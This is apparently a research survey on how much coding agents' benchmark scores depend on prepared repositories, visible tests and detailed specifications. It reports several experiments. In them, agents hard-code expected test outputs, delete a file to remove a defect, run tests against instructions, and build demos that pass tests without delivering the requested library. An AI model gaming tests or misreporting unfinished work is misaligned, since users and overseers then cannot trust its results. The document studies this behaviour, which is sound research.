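# How much long-running coding agents depend on prepared repositories and tests

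## What a coding agent is given before it starts work

A coding agent is a large language model that uses software tools in a loop to read files, edit them and run commands until it reports that the task is done. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are well-known examples. Early coding assistants completed single lines or functions, but agents now make changes across whole software projects, and some work unsupervised for hours or days. People usually give them a working codebase, automated tests, a machine with the right software installed and a written description of the job. Most published scores come from agents that had all of this. A lot of real software has old code, few tests and no written requirements, so it matters how much agents' performance depends on this preparation.

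### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version of the cycle. A program on the user's machine assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current directory and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists files or runs a test. The program executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. For a bug fix, this usually means searching the code, opening a few files, changing some lines, running a command, reading the error and revising. The cycle ends when the model returns a message without a tool call. The loop itself does not check that message, so it can stop while the code is still broken.

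One request can take hundreds of tool calls, and the conversation can outgrow the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. Codex then compacts the conversation, replacing it with a shorter version. A long run can also come from an outer script that calls the agent repeatedly. Osmani's *Self-Improving Coding Agents* describes a script that picks the next unfinished task from a list, calls the agent with a prompt for it, runs the tests, and repeats until the list is empty or the script reaches its limit. A three-day run may therefore be one long conversation or several hundred short ones. If the agent restarts for every task, its only information about earlier work is in the prompt and the files.

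### What "long-running" means

Researchers measure task length in human hours, agent hours or steps, which don't convert neatly into one another. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses human hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For each agent, it then fits a logistic curve relating the probability of success to human task time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

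That figure describes the difficulty of tasks. An agent with a two-hour horizon does not work for two hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would also treat a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a single thousand-hour task. In an update to its task suite, METR (2026) counted 31 of 228 tasks as long, meaning eight or more human hours, and it regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with that suite. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) says that all of the tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long human work requires collaboration.

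Agents can be given much less time than a professional engineer might need. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic grading, and estimated that its tasks may take a professional engineer hours to days. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) allows an agent 50 minutes per task on a revised version.

Steps, roughly the number of times the loop repeats, are easy to count, but the counts are hard to compare. Deng and colleagues capped their agents at 50 turns, while *SWE-Touch* (2026) raised its limit from 100 steps to 500 for larger tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten models the same chains of 20 consecutive requests. The median number of model calls per chain ranged from 182 for GPT-6 Astra to 739 for GLM-5.3-Flash, so a step count partly reflects how much a given model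 does in each call.

### Kinds of support

The table lists what people may put in place before the loop starts, and what falls to the agent when they do not.

| Support | What it is | Without it, the agent must |
|---|---|---|
| Starting repository | The code, history and documents the agent finds when it begins | Design and write the project from scratch |
| Visible tests | Tests the agent can run while it works | Write its own, or judge the code by reading |
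| Oracle | Anything that reliably says whether an output is right, such as a reference program or a trusted test suite | Work out the right output itself |
| Precise specification | A text that states the wanted behaviour, down to names and formats | Guess, or ask |
| Installed environment | A machine with the languages, dependencies and services the project needs | Install and configure them |
| Instruction file | A document in the repository, such as AGENTS.md, that tells agents how to work there | Infer the project's conventions from the code |
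| Harness | The software around the model: tools, prompts, memory, loop, division of work | Not applicable: a bare model only returns text |

Unlike the inputs in the other rows, the harness in the last row can't be removed, because a model without a harness isn't an agent. An experiment can only replace it with another harness or strip it down. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an evaluation of "an agent" measures the harness and the model together.

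Many papers call the harness a scaffold. On a Thoughtworks podcast, the engineer Birgitta Böckeler noted that "harness" can also include whatever users add around a ready-made agent, such as guidelines, specifications and code-analysis tools. This report uses the narrow sense and refers to the additions by their own names. Böckeler divides them into guides, which supply in advance what the agent will need, and sensors, which give it feedback on what it has produced. An instruction file is a guide, and a visible test is a sensor. A visible test suite is also an oracle, but only to the extent that it is complete and correct.

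### One benchmark task, piece by piece

Most benchmarks for coding agents descend from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). Its authors collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, from 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They kept the merged pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change, and discarded any candidate that failed to install or had no test that went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

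SWE-Bench Pro follows the same plan, with more of the work done by hand. One of its tasks comes from Open Library, an Internet Archive project that aims to have a web page for every book published. Open Library's BookWorm component fetches book data from Amazon and the ISBNdb database, and the agent has to add Google Books as a fallback.

The agent starts with a snapshot of the repository at its base commit, just before the developers made this change. The snapshot comes in a container with the project's dependencies already installed. Professional engineers assembled each container by hand, adding system packages and build tools until the code and its tests ran. Deng and colleagues then ran the tests several times against the developers' own solution, the reference patch, and dropped tasks whose tests did not pass consistently.

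People also wrote the text. The raw material is often thin. For another task in the set, it was a one-line commit message about importing contacts in the vCard 4.0 format, with no description. The rewritten version explains who the problem affects, how to reproduce it and what the importer should do with fields it does not recognise. For Open Library, the issue text describes the problem, the reason to solve it and the criteria for success. Eight further requirements follow, including that the code must log a warning and skip the record if Google Books returns more than one result for an ISBN. An interface section then lists the functions the tests will call, with their files, inputs and outputs, because a correct solution that used different function names would otherwise fail.

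Grading uses two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests check the new behaviour, so they fail on the snapshot and must pass after the change. Regression tests, or pass-to-pass tests, check existing behaviour and must pass both before and after. Under a slightly simplified version of the definition in *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026), an agent resolves a task if its patch applies to the snapshot and every test in both sets then passes. The resolve rate is the share of tasks that an agent resolves, with no partial credit. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, which researchers often estimate by averaging several attempts.

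A good score is therefore informative only if the tests are good. Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes the tests and every other solution fails. This standard is hard to meet because tests only sample a program's behaviour, and people spend much of their effort trying to get close to it. *RealSWE* (2026) reports that 93 developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and removed those with vague descriptions or unsuitable tests, leaving the 500 that make up SWE-bench Verified.

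Automation can do some of this labour, but the tasks are still selected. The pipeline in *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) began with 29.5 million pull requests and ended with 32,079 tasks, after 583,809 container builds. The first large cut removed pull requests that didn't include tests. Ordinary benchmark scores therefore provide very little evidence about projects where changes are normally made without tests.

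### Tests as feedback and tests as grader

The fail-to-pass tests are hidden from the Open Library agent, and the grader adds them after the agent has finished. The project's older tests are still in the snapshot, and the agent can run them at any time. An agent on this kind of benchmark therefore has some tests to work with, but not the ones that describe the new feature.

Tests can grade an agent's code, and they can also give the agent feedback that changes what it writes next. To measure how much the feedback helps, an experiment has to withhold it while keeping the grader. If the visible tests are the same as the hidden tests used for grading, an agent can score well by fitting its code to those particular checks.

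Cuadron and Gupta's agents write and run tests in one container, while the hidden tests run in another. The agent is never told whether its work passed the hidden tests. A silent miss is work that an agent submits as finished but that fails the hidden tests. A regression is a test that passed before the submission and fails after it.

Running tests can show an agent what the task description leaves unclear. Anthropic observes that two engineers can read the same description and disagree about edge cases, which a test suite resolves. Its example is a task that asks for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests expect a particular path. An agent that can run those tests may learn the path from the error message instead of having to guess. SWE-Bench Pro supplies such details in long written lists of requirements, so an agent with one of those lists loses less information when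 the tests are removed than an agent with a two-line request.

Tests also help an agent avoid breaking code that already works. The average codebase in the original SWE-bench has 438,000 lines of non-test code, and an edit to one function can break a caller several folders away. An agent that has read a dozen files is unlikely to notice the break, but a regression test can detect it in seconds.

Tests also help the agent decide when to stop. The loop ends with a message from the model, so an agent without tests must rely on its own judgement of its work. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe an agent that wrote a solution, reread it, found it satisfactory and quit. The remedy was a harness that required a verification pass before the agent could finish. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes long work as a cycle of planning, implementing, validating and repairing, and the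 agent needs tests or other checks to run in the validation step.

Other kinds of feedback provide only some of this information. An agent that sees only a message that verification failed knows to continue, but not what the code should do or which old feature broke.

### Why there is no single percentage

It is hard to attribute a fixed share of an agent's performance to preparation because the kinds of support interact. The following resolve rates, all invented, illustrate this for an imaginary agent and two factors.

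| Invented resolve rates | Visible tests | No visible tests |
|---|---|---|
| Clean code | 80% | 70% |
| Messy code | 60% | 20% |

Removing the tests lowers this agent's score by 10 points in clean code and by 40 in messy code. One plausible reason is that the agent can see what an edit will affect by reading clean code, but has to run messy code to find out. Compared with messy code, clean code raises the score by 20 points when the agent has tests and by 50 when it doesn't.

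Losing both the tests and the clean code lowers the result by 60 points from the top left corner, twice the sum of the drops from losing each one alone (10 and 20). Starting from the bottom right corner, the separate gains of 40 and 50 add up to 90, which is more than the 60 points gained by adding both. Averaging over both orders gives 25 points for the tests and 35 for the clean code. These averages add up to 60, but neither matches an effect in the table, where the tests add 10 points with clean code and 40 without it, and clean code adds 20 points with tests and 50 without them.

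It would also be wrong to attribute 60 of the 80 points, or 75%, to preparation, because even in the worst cell the agent had a harness, a working machine and a description of the task. Real interactions could also run the other way. For example, code may be so tangled that its tests fail for unrelated reasons and mislead the agent more than they help. A different model would also have a different table. We can answer only the narrower question of how much one kind of support helps a given model on given tasks when the rest of the support is held at a stated level.

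### What different kinds of evidence can show

Controlled experiments come closest to answering this question. They hold the model and the tasks fixed and change one thing, often through an ablation, which removes a component and measures the difference. A well-run experiment supports a causal claim, but it usually covers only two cells of a table like the one above.

Comparisons between benchmarks are broader but less controlled, because the tasks differ as well as the support given to the agent. In the samples that *SWE-Touch* uses, the reference patches average about 13 changed lines for SWE-bench Verified and about 730 for DeepSWE, a newer benchmark of larger tasks. A lower score on DeepSWE could therefore be due to less support, larger tasks or both.

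Each case report describes a single large build and is typically written by the company that ran it. These reports can prove that something is possible and record in detail what people gave the agent. They rarely include a second run without that help, and failed projects are less likely to be published.

Field studies examine real repositories and whether maintainers accept agents' changes, which hidden tests don't measure. But teams choose where to use agents. If they prefer well-tested projects or hand over only easy changes, a link between tests and success may reflect those choices as much as any help from the tests.

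## Bug-fixing experiments that withhold or supply tests

Short bug fixes are the easiest tasks for studying how tests affect coding agents. The agent gets one bug report and one repository, the fix is usually a few lines long, and a run takes minutes, so researchers can repeat the same tasks under many conditions.

### Forbidding agents to run code

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied only how freely an agent could execute code. They used 200 tasks: the first 100 from SWE-bench Verified and the first 100 from SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task version of the benchmark. Three agents attempted every task under five conditions, for a total of 3,000 attempts. Two were commercial products, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex running GPT-5.2. The third was the open-source OpenCode running Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker model.

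In the strictest condition, the prompt forbade the agent to run tests or project scripts, and the machine was supposed to lack the project's dependencies. The agent could search and edit files, and it had a basic Python interpreter for simple commands. Two other conditions set budgets of one and three test runs. A fourth allowed any number of runs but asked the agent to keep their cost in mind, and the last had no restrictions. The same hidden tests graded the patches in every condition.

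| Resolve rate (%) | No execution | Budget of 1 run | Budget of 3 runs | Asked to mind cost | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

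Banning execution lowered the two commercial agents' success rates by an average of 1.25 percentage points. The four individual results ranged from a 3-point drop to a 1-point gain, and none was statistically significant. Across all three agents, 547 of the 600 pairs of attempts with and without execution had the same outcome. In the remaining pairs, the agent succeeded only with execution in 29 and only without it in 24.

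A small experiment can find no significant difference even when there is a real effect, so Lin and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. Only Codex on Verified passed. With 100 tasks per row, the other results are compatible with a loss somewhat larger than 5 points.

Under the ban, Claude Code used 56–62% fewer tokens and took about half as long. Codex used only 1–14% fewer tokens, because test output made up a small part of what it processed. OpenCode did best when limited to one test run. When it could run tests freely, their output took up much of its 65,000-token context window, and it produced a patch for only 50 tasks on Lite, compared with 74 under the one-run limit.

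### Why the ban cost so little

Lin and colleagues found that running code did little to help agents find bugs or check fixes on these tasks. When a commercial agent solved a task both with and without execution, it edited at least one of the right files more than 95% of the time in both conditions, so reading the code was usually enough to find a file that needed changing. Claude Code ran code to reproduce the bug before editing in 55% of those tasks, but only about half of these runs returned anything that pointed towards the fault, such as a file path or a line number.

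The commercial agents also made only one edit in 54% to 66% of their runs. If that edit was correct, running a test afterwards could only confirm it.

Agents that were free to run code often saw their own checks pass on a broken patch. Lin and colleagues looked at tasks that an agent failed in both conditions and on which it had run some check after editing. At least one of the agent's own checks passed in 81% of these cases for Claude Code and in all of them for Codex. The agents chose or wrote tests that did not cover the behaviour the hidden tests examined. "At least one" is a loose criterion, since an agent may run an unrelated test that passes, or see a pass early on and a failure later.

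OpenCode failed differently because its model was usually too weak to write a patch that passed even its own tests. It ran a check after editing in only about half of its failed tasks, and at least one check passed in only 11% of those.

### How far the result reaches

The ban relied partly on asking the agent not to run tests, and Claude Code did not always comply. It tried to run tests about 0.8 times per task, and most of these attempts reached the tests even though the dependencies were supposed to be missing. It got a usable pass or fail about 0.4 times per task, compared with about five times when unrestricted. Lin and colleagues then repeated the Verified tasks with Claude Code while blocking test commands in the tool itself. It solved 63 of 100 tasks, compared with 67 when it could run tests freely. This 4-point gap is larger than the headline average but still modest.

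Other experiments have found larger losses. In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents a minimal Linux machine with a copy of the repository but none of the project's dependencies or test tools. Frontier models running in the OpenHands harness lost between 3.0 and 13.9 points compared with a fully prepared machine. Lin and colleagues' figure of 1.25 points clearly does not apply to every model and benchmark, but the setups differ too much to say why some of these losses are so much larger.

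The bugs were also small. Of the 100 Verified tasks, 62 had a reference patch with one block of changes, and only 13 had four or more blocks. Claude Code solved six of those 13 without execution and three with it. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that execution does not become more useful as fixes become more complex, and suggest that test output may distract an agent from a problem that spans several places. Thirteen tasks are too few to settle whether execution helps more with complex fixes. Even the largest of them are much smaller than the 20-request chains in Cuadron and Gupta's BOBA or the whole projects that agents build in NL2Repo-Bench.

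Memorisation could make the ban on execution look less harmful than it would be on new code, since a model that has memorised a published fix can reproduce it without running tests. The fixes in SWE-bench have been public for years. Lin and colleagues compared the patches each agent wrote with and without execution, and the two were identical in 24% of cases for Claude Code, 14% for OpenCode and 1% for Codex. These rates are evidence against word-for-word recall, but a model could have memorised which function to change and still write the change differently each time.

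They also point out that OpenCode's model finished training before SWE-bench Verified appeared, but Verified is a selection from the original SWE-bench of 2023, so the tasks are older. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found a gap of nearly 20 points between scores on Verified and on tasks filtered by date to exclude those a model may have seen in training. OpenCode also solved so few tasks when unrestricted, 6% on Lite and 14% on Verified, that a ban had little room to lower its scores.

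Both commercial models date from 2025, and later models may use execution differently. Even agents from that period differed widely in how often they ran tests. In 7,745 public runs on SWE-bench, Lin and colleagues counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task, but GPT-5.2 in one harness averaged 2.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 in another averaged 18.7. A ban on running tests therefore removes many more test runs from the second agent than from the first.

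### Tests that agents write for themselves

Agents often write new tests while working on a bug. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined this practice in six models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The models ran in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that gives the model a command line and a short suggestion to test edge cases, but otherwise leaves testing to the model.

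How often a model wrote tests had little relation to how many tasks it resolved. GPT-5.2 created a test file on 2.4% of tasks and resolved 71.8%, while Claude Opus 4.5 created one on 83.6% and resolved 74.4%. Kimi K2 Thinking and MiniMax M2 wrote test files on nearly every task and resolved 63.4% and 61.0%. The models also differ in general ability, so these comparisons cannot show whether a given model would do better if it tested more or less.

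The agents largely used test files to see how the program behaved. A test normally contains assertions, such as `assert result == expected`, which fail automatically if the condition is false. The agents' files contained more print statements than assertions. These statements, such as `print(result)`, display a value for the agent to read. On tasks it solved with the help of a test file, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 5 assertions and 20 such print statements.

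For each of the five models that wrote enough files to analyse, more than half of the assertions compared a result with an exact expected value, which the agent had to work out itself. If the agent misunderstood the bug report, it could make the same mistake in both the patch and the test, and the test would then pass.

Chen and colleagues then asked two models to write at least one new test file and told two others, which normally wrote many, not to write any.

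| Model | Instruction | Tasks where test writing changed as asked | Solved before and after, of 500 | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Do not write tests | 68.0% | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Do not write tests | 74.6% | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

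None of the changes in solved tasks was significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. Some of this is probably ordinary variation between runs, since the researchers ran each condition only once.

The two models that stopped writing tests used far fewer tokens but solved 13 and 9 fewer tasks. For Kimi, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, and Chen and colleagues say they have not shown the two conditions to be equally effective. The instruction still let agents run the project's existing tests or type a quick check on the command line without saving a file. The baseline runs came from a public leaderboard, and some used a slightly different version of the harness. The experiment shows that the agents' own test files added little on these tasks, but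 not that testing in general added little.

### Supplying the hidden tests

In *TDFlow*, Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025) gave agents the human-written tests that SWE-bench normally hides. TDFlow is a harness that divides a repair among several sub-agents, each a separate run of a model with a narrow job. One reads the repository and the failing tests and proposes a patch. TDFlow runs all the tests on the patch, and a sub-agent with a debugger then investigates each test that still fails and writes a report. The reports are used to propose the next patch, and the process runs for up to ten rounds.

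On SWE-bench Verified, TDFlow with GPT-5 scored 94.3% when given the human-written tests and 68.0% when given tests that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote from the bug report. The higher score excludes 45 tasks that did not fit the workflow. Counting those as failures would still leave it at about 86%.

Some of the model-written tests were wrong. Han and colleagues call a generated test valid if it fails on the original code and passes with the developers' own fix. TDFlow solved 93.3% of the tasks where all the generated tests were valid, about the same rate as with the human tests. They conclude that writing the right test is now the main obstacle, and that fixing the code afterwards is comparatively easy. The comparison probably exaggerates this a little, because a model is more likely to write valid tests for clearly described bugs, which may also be easier to fix.

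The 94.3% result is not comparable with an ordinary benchmark score because the agent could see the tests used to grade it. Three programmers inspected 800 runs for tricks such as hard-coding the expected output and found seven, which Han and colleagues counted as failures. Outright cheating is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though some patches may still fit only those tests.

The gain also combines several kinds of help, since the tests served as a specification, as feedback and as a signal to stop. When no patch passed every test, TDFlow also used them to pick the best candidate. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, that tests given in advance change the information available to a model. An improvement could therefore come from a better specification, whether or not the model also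 runs the tests and revises its patch.

How the harness uses the tests matters too. Han and colleagues gave the hidden tests to five systems on SWE-bench Lite, all with GPT-4.1:

| System, given the hidden tests | Resolve rate on Lite |
|---|---|
| OpenHands | 47.8% |
| ExpeRepair | 48.6% |
| SWE-agent | 49.0% |
| Agentless | 61.0% |
| TDFlow | 88.8% |

Some runs failed for technical reasons, so the scores cover slightly different sets of tasks. Han and colleagues also adapted the other systems to a setting they were not designed for. Still, several agents solved only about half the tasks even when given the exact tests they had to pass. On Verified, removing the debugging sub-agent lowered TDFlow's score from 94.3% to 87.2%.

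### Choosing among old tests

A project seldom has a test for a bug that nobody has fixed. It usually has regression tests for the code around the bug, but there may be too many to run after every edit. The projects in SWE-bench Verified average 11,769 tests per task. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?*, built a tool called TestPrune that selects a few relevant ones. A language model uses the bug report to identify the functions most likely to be at fault, then picks ten test files that may exercise them. TestPrune runs those tests, records which lines of the suspect functions each one executes, and keeps adding the tests that cover the most lines not yet covered. This leaves about nine tests, which take 52 seconds to run, compared with an average of nearly 24 minutes for the full suites.

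Chen, Ahmed and colleagues gave two agents a command that runs the selected tests and told them to use it at the start and again after producing a patch. The share of tasks solved rose from 65.0% to 70.2% on Verified for Trae Agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 56.7% to 62.0% on Lite for SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4. Both gains were significant. They are 5.2 and 5.3 percentage points, the measure used for the ban on execution, but the paper reports them as relative increases of 8.0% and 9.4% in the number of solved tasks. The average cost per task also fell, by 8% for Trae Agent and 23% for SWE-agent.

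In one repair, for example, the agent had to fix a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, that returned the wrong related record for certain database queries passing through several levels of relations. The agent's first patch fixed those queries but broke simpler ones with a single level. With the selected tests, it noticed the problem at step 51 and had a correct fix by step 57. Without them, it noticed at step 64, made and undid fixes for more than 50 further steps, and submitted a wrong patch.

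The selected tests also caused the agents to fail some tasks they had solved before. SWE-agent solved 24 new tasks but lost 8, and Trae Agent gained 43 but lost 17. In most of the lost cases, the tests covered the relevant code but missed the specific bug. They all passed, and the agent took this as confirmation and stopped.

All of these tests were already in the repositories, and the unmodified agents were free to run them. The gain came from finding the right ones and being told to run them, and the agent experiments cannot separate these two effects. Agentless generates 40 candidate patches and uses tests to choose one, so the researchers could isolate the effect of test selection by keeping the candidates the same and replacing only the regression tests used for the choice. TestPrune's selection alone raised Agentless's resolve rate by 1.0 to 1.7 percentage points, depending on the model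 and benchmark. Adding better tests that reproduced the reported bug brought the total gain to 3.0 to 5.0 points, so regression tests of old behaviour accounted for only part of the total gain.

An outside check can help more when it also identifies the fault. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gave three agents findings from a commercial code checker, which located each rule violation and described what a repair should achieve. The repair rate on defects that the researchers had planted rose by 43 to 48 percentage points, to between 69% and 93%. This task is easier than most of SWE-bench because the agent doesn't have to find the problem. The agents also took an unwanted shortcut by deleting the file that contained the defect. When the researchers turned off a check for such deletions, the number of deletions by the agent using a Sonnet model rose from 2 to 29 in 125 runs.

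### Bugs that are already fixed

Bug reports go out of date, so an agent may be asked to fix something that already works. Gloaguen and colleagues took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the developers' fix, and then gave agents the original bug report. The correct response was to leave the program's code alone, although adding tests or documentation was acceptable. Across five models from 2025 and 2026, agents made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

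In the standard condition, the agents had a working environment and the repository's history, in which the most recent change was the fix itself. Removing both lowered the share of cases in which the agent correctly left the code alone from 65.0% to 50.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 60.5% to 52.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. The researchers removed the two together, so their separate effects are unknown. Adding a correct test for the fixed bug to the standard condition raised the shares to 72.7% and 70.0%, respectively. Even then, both agents made needless edits in more than a quarter of cases.

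The agents' mistakes came partly from how they understood the task. In a sample of runs, agents sometimes recognised that the bug was gone and changed the code anyway. Telling agents to reproduce the bug first, and to change nothing if it was absent, raised correct decisions to 80.5% for Sonnet 4.6 and 88.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. With this instruction but without the history and environment, both models did better than they had with the history and environment and a plain bug report. Telling them only to reproduce the bug and then fix it made no real difference to Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse.

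The same instruction, to make no changes if the bug was absent, backfired when the existing fix was faulty. For 150 tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues applied an incorrect patch from a weak model before giving the code to the agents. The agents had a working environment and could run anything they liked, but they did not have the hidden tests that the patch failed. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the added instruction, these figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

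An agent can run a program to see what it does, but it needs a correct expectation to judge whether that behavior is right. In these cases, the agents' own expectations were often too weak to expose the faulty patch. Being allowed to run code is therefore a different kind of support from having the right tests. The small loss Lin and colleagues reported is evidence about the value of running code on small, well-known bugs, not about the value of a good test suite.

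## Building whole projects with and without the tests

An agent that writes a whole library has to decide hundreds of details, such as the file layout, the function names and the behaviour of every option. A bug-fixing agent can read most of these from the existing code. When Lin and colleagues banned bug-fixing agents from running code, the agents' scores fell by only about one percentage point. But when researchers gave agents the grading tests for larger jobs, scores rose by 19 to 50 points.

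### Adding the tests to a specification

In *NL2Repo-Bench*, Ding, Long and colleagues (2025) asked agents to recreate 104 open-source Python libraries. Each agent started with an empty folder and a single document, which averaged about 18,800 tokens, and had no step limit. The score is the average share of the original library's tests that the agent's version passed, so it gives partial credit, unlike a resolve rate.

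Even the agents without tests had an unusually complete specification. Annotators wrote the document by working backwards from the finished library. They used a program to list every class and function, and described the name, inputs, outputs and behaviour of each. They also listed the required packages and the file layout, and rewrote unclear passages that caused trial runs to fail.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code passed 40.2% of the tests when given only the document. Ding and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the whole test suite visible.

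| Size of original library | Libraries | Tests passed, document only | Tests passed, document and tests | Libraries passing every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,500 lines | 26 | 51.8% | 73.2% | 1 → 9 |
| 1,500 to 4,000 lines | 46 | 44.5% | 67.5% | 1 → 7 |
| Over 4,000 lines | 32 | 25.1% | 35.6% | 1 → 2 |
| All | 104 | 40.2% | 59.4% | 3 → 18 |

The visible tests were also the grading tests, so the 19-point gain is closer to an upper limit than to what an ordinary test suite would add. Some of the gain probably came from fixing errors that an agent would notice the first time it ran the tests. Common failures in the main experiment included packages that would not import because a file was missing, and functions whose signatures did not match those used in the tests. Ding and colleagues did not report which failures disappeared once the agent could see the tests.

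Even with the tests, 86 of the 104 libraries failed at least one check that the agent could have read and run. The gain from the tests was also only about half as large for the biggest libraries as for the others. Missing information about the desired behaviour therefore explains only part of the failures. Ding and colleagues attribute the rest to the difficulty of coordinating a lot of code over a long run.

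Some other models in the main experiment stopped too early. Qwen3-Thinking declared the job finished within 100 turns on 49% of tasks. GPT-5 ended about 85% of its runs without declaring the job finished, typically because it had paused to ask whether to continue. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the tasks with visible tests, so the experiment can't show whether a failing test suite would have kept these models working.

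These results describe models from 2025, and newer ones build much more from a specification alone. In *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote command-line programs from detailed specifications without seeing the tests. GPT-6 Astra's programs passed 92.7% of the tests on average, so seeing the tests could have raised its score by at most 7.3 points. The two benchmarks use different programs and specifications, so their scores are not directly comparable.

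### Hiding the names that the tests call

In *FeatureBench*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much agents benefit from knowing which functions the tests will call. They ran a Python project's tests to trace which functions a feature depended on, removed those functions without breaking other features, and had the agent write them again. For features inside an existing repository, the removed code averaged 790 lines, compared with 33 lines for a typical SWE-bench fix.

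The standard task description gives the import path and signature of each function that the tests call. Zhou and colleagues removed this information from a random sample of 30 tasks. In a separate condition, they kept the information and also showed the agent the grading tests.

| Tasks resolved, of 30 | Standard description | No signatures or call paths | Visible grading tests |
|---|---|---|---|
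| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 (10.0%) | 1 (3.3%) | 18 (60.0%) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 6 (20.0%) | 5 (16.7%) | 19 (63.3%) |

Zhou and colleagues say that removing signatures markedly lowers performance, and conclude that clear interfaces are critical for agents' reasoning. The evidence is weak, because the loss is two tasks for one model and one for the other. The loss may also come from the grading, which rejects correct functions that have different names. The gains from visible tests, 15 and 13 tasks, are much too large to dismiss in the same way.

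The full benchmark of 200 tasks also includes 34 in which the agent writes a feature from scratch, without the surrounding repository. GPT-5.1-Codex resolved 13.9% of the tasks set inside a repository and 5.9% of those from scratch. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code resolved 11.4% and 8.8%. DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly better from scratch (5.9%) than inside a repository (4.8%). Because 5.9% of 34 is only two tasks, these figures are weak evidence about the value of the existing code.

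### Passing the tests without delivering the library

A high score is less useful if the tests pass for the wrong reason. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, examined what agents had delivered after scoring well. The agents had to recreate a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's library of interface components. The original was built with React, and the agents had to write a reusable version for Angular, another framework for building web interfaces. They could read the React source code, which served as the specification.

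The researchers used GitHub's Copilot CLI with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model attempted the task three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 18 runs:

- In the first condition, the agent had no access to the 222 grading tests. Its instructions were to check its work against the React version and stop when it believed the job was complete.
- In the second, the agent could run the tests as often as it liked. It saw each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code. The instructions called the tests "a development aid, not as the goal".
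- The third condition offered the same tests but dropped this caution and some other guidance.

All three conditions asked for reusable building blocks rather than a single demonstration page.

The tests automatically operate a web browser, clicking and typing as a user would. They need a page to run on, so agents with access to the tests also had to build a demo, a small application that displays the table. Agents without access built only the library, and the researchers wrote a demo by hand for each library so that the same tests could grade it. They estimate that errors in this process changed each score by one to eight tests.

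Without the tests, the six runs scored between 148 and 189 out of 222. The agents wrote their own unit tests, but these covered little of the table's interactive behaviour. One agent considered testing its work in a browser but decided its unit tests were enough. With access to the tests, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. In the twelfth, GPT-5.5 never ran the tests, stopped after about nine minutes and scored 161.

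Having the tests also led the agents to work longer. Claude spent 17 to 27 minutes on the task without them and 65 to 221 minutes with them, running the suite 35 to 114 times per attempt. Some of the higher score may therefore come from the extra work.

### Checking which code the tests exercised

Ma and colleagues then audited four parts of each delivery: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around the table with the keyboard. For each part, they looked for library code that stored and changed the relevant information, such as the current column widths. If they found none, they classed the part as absent. If they found some, they counted the places where the demo used it. If the demo never used it, they classed the part as unused, because the demo must have contained its own copy of the behaviour.

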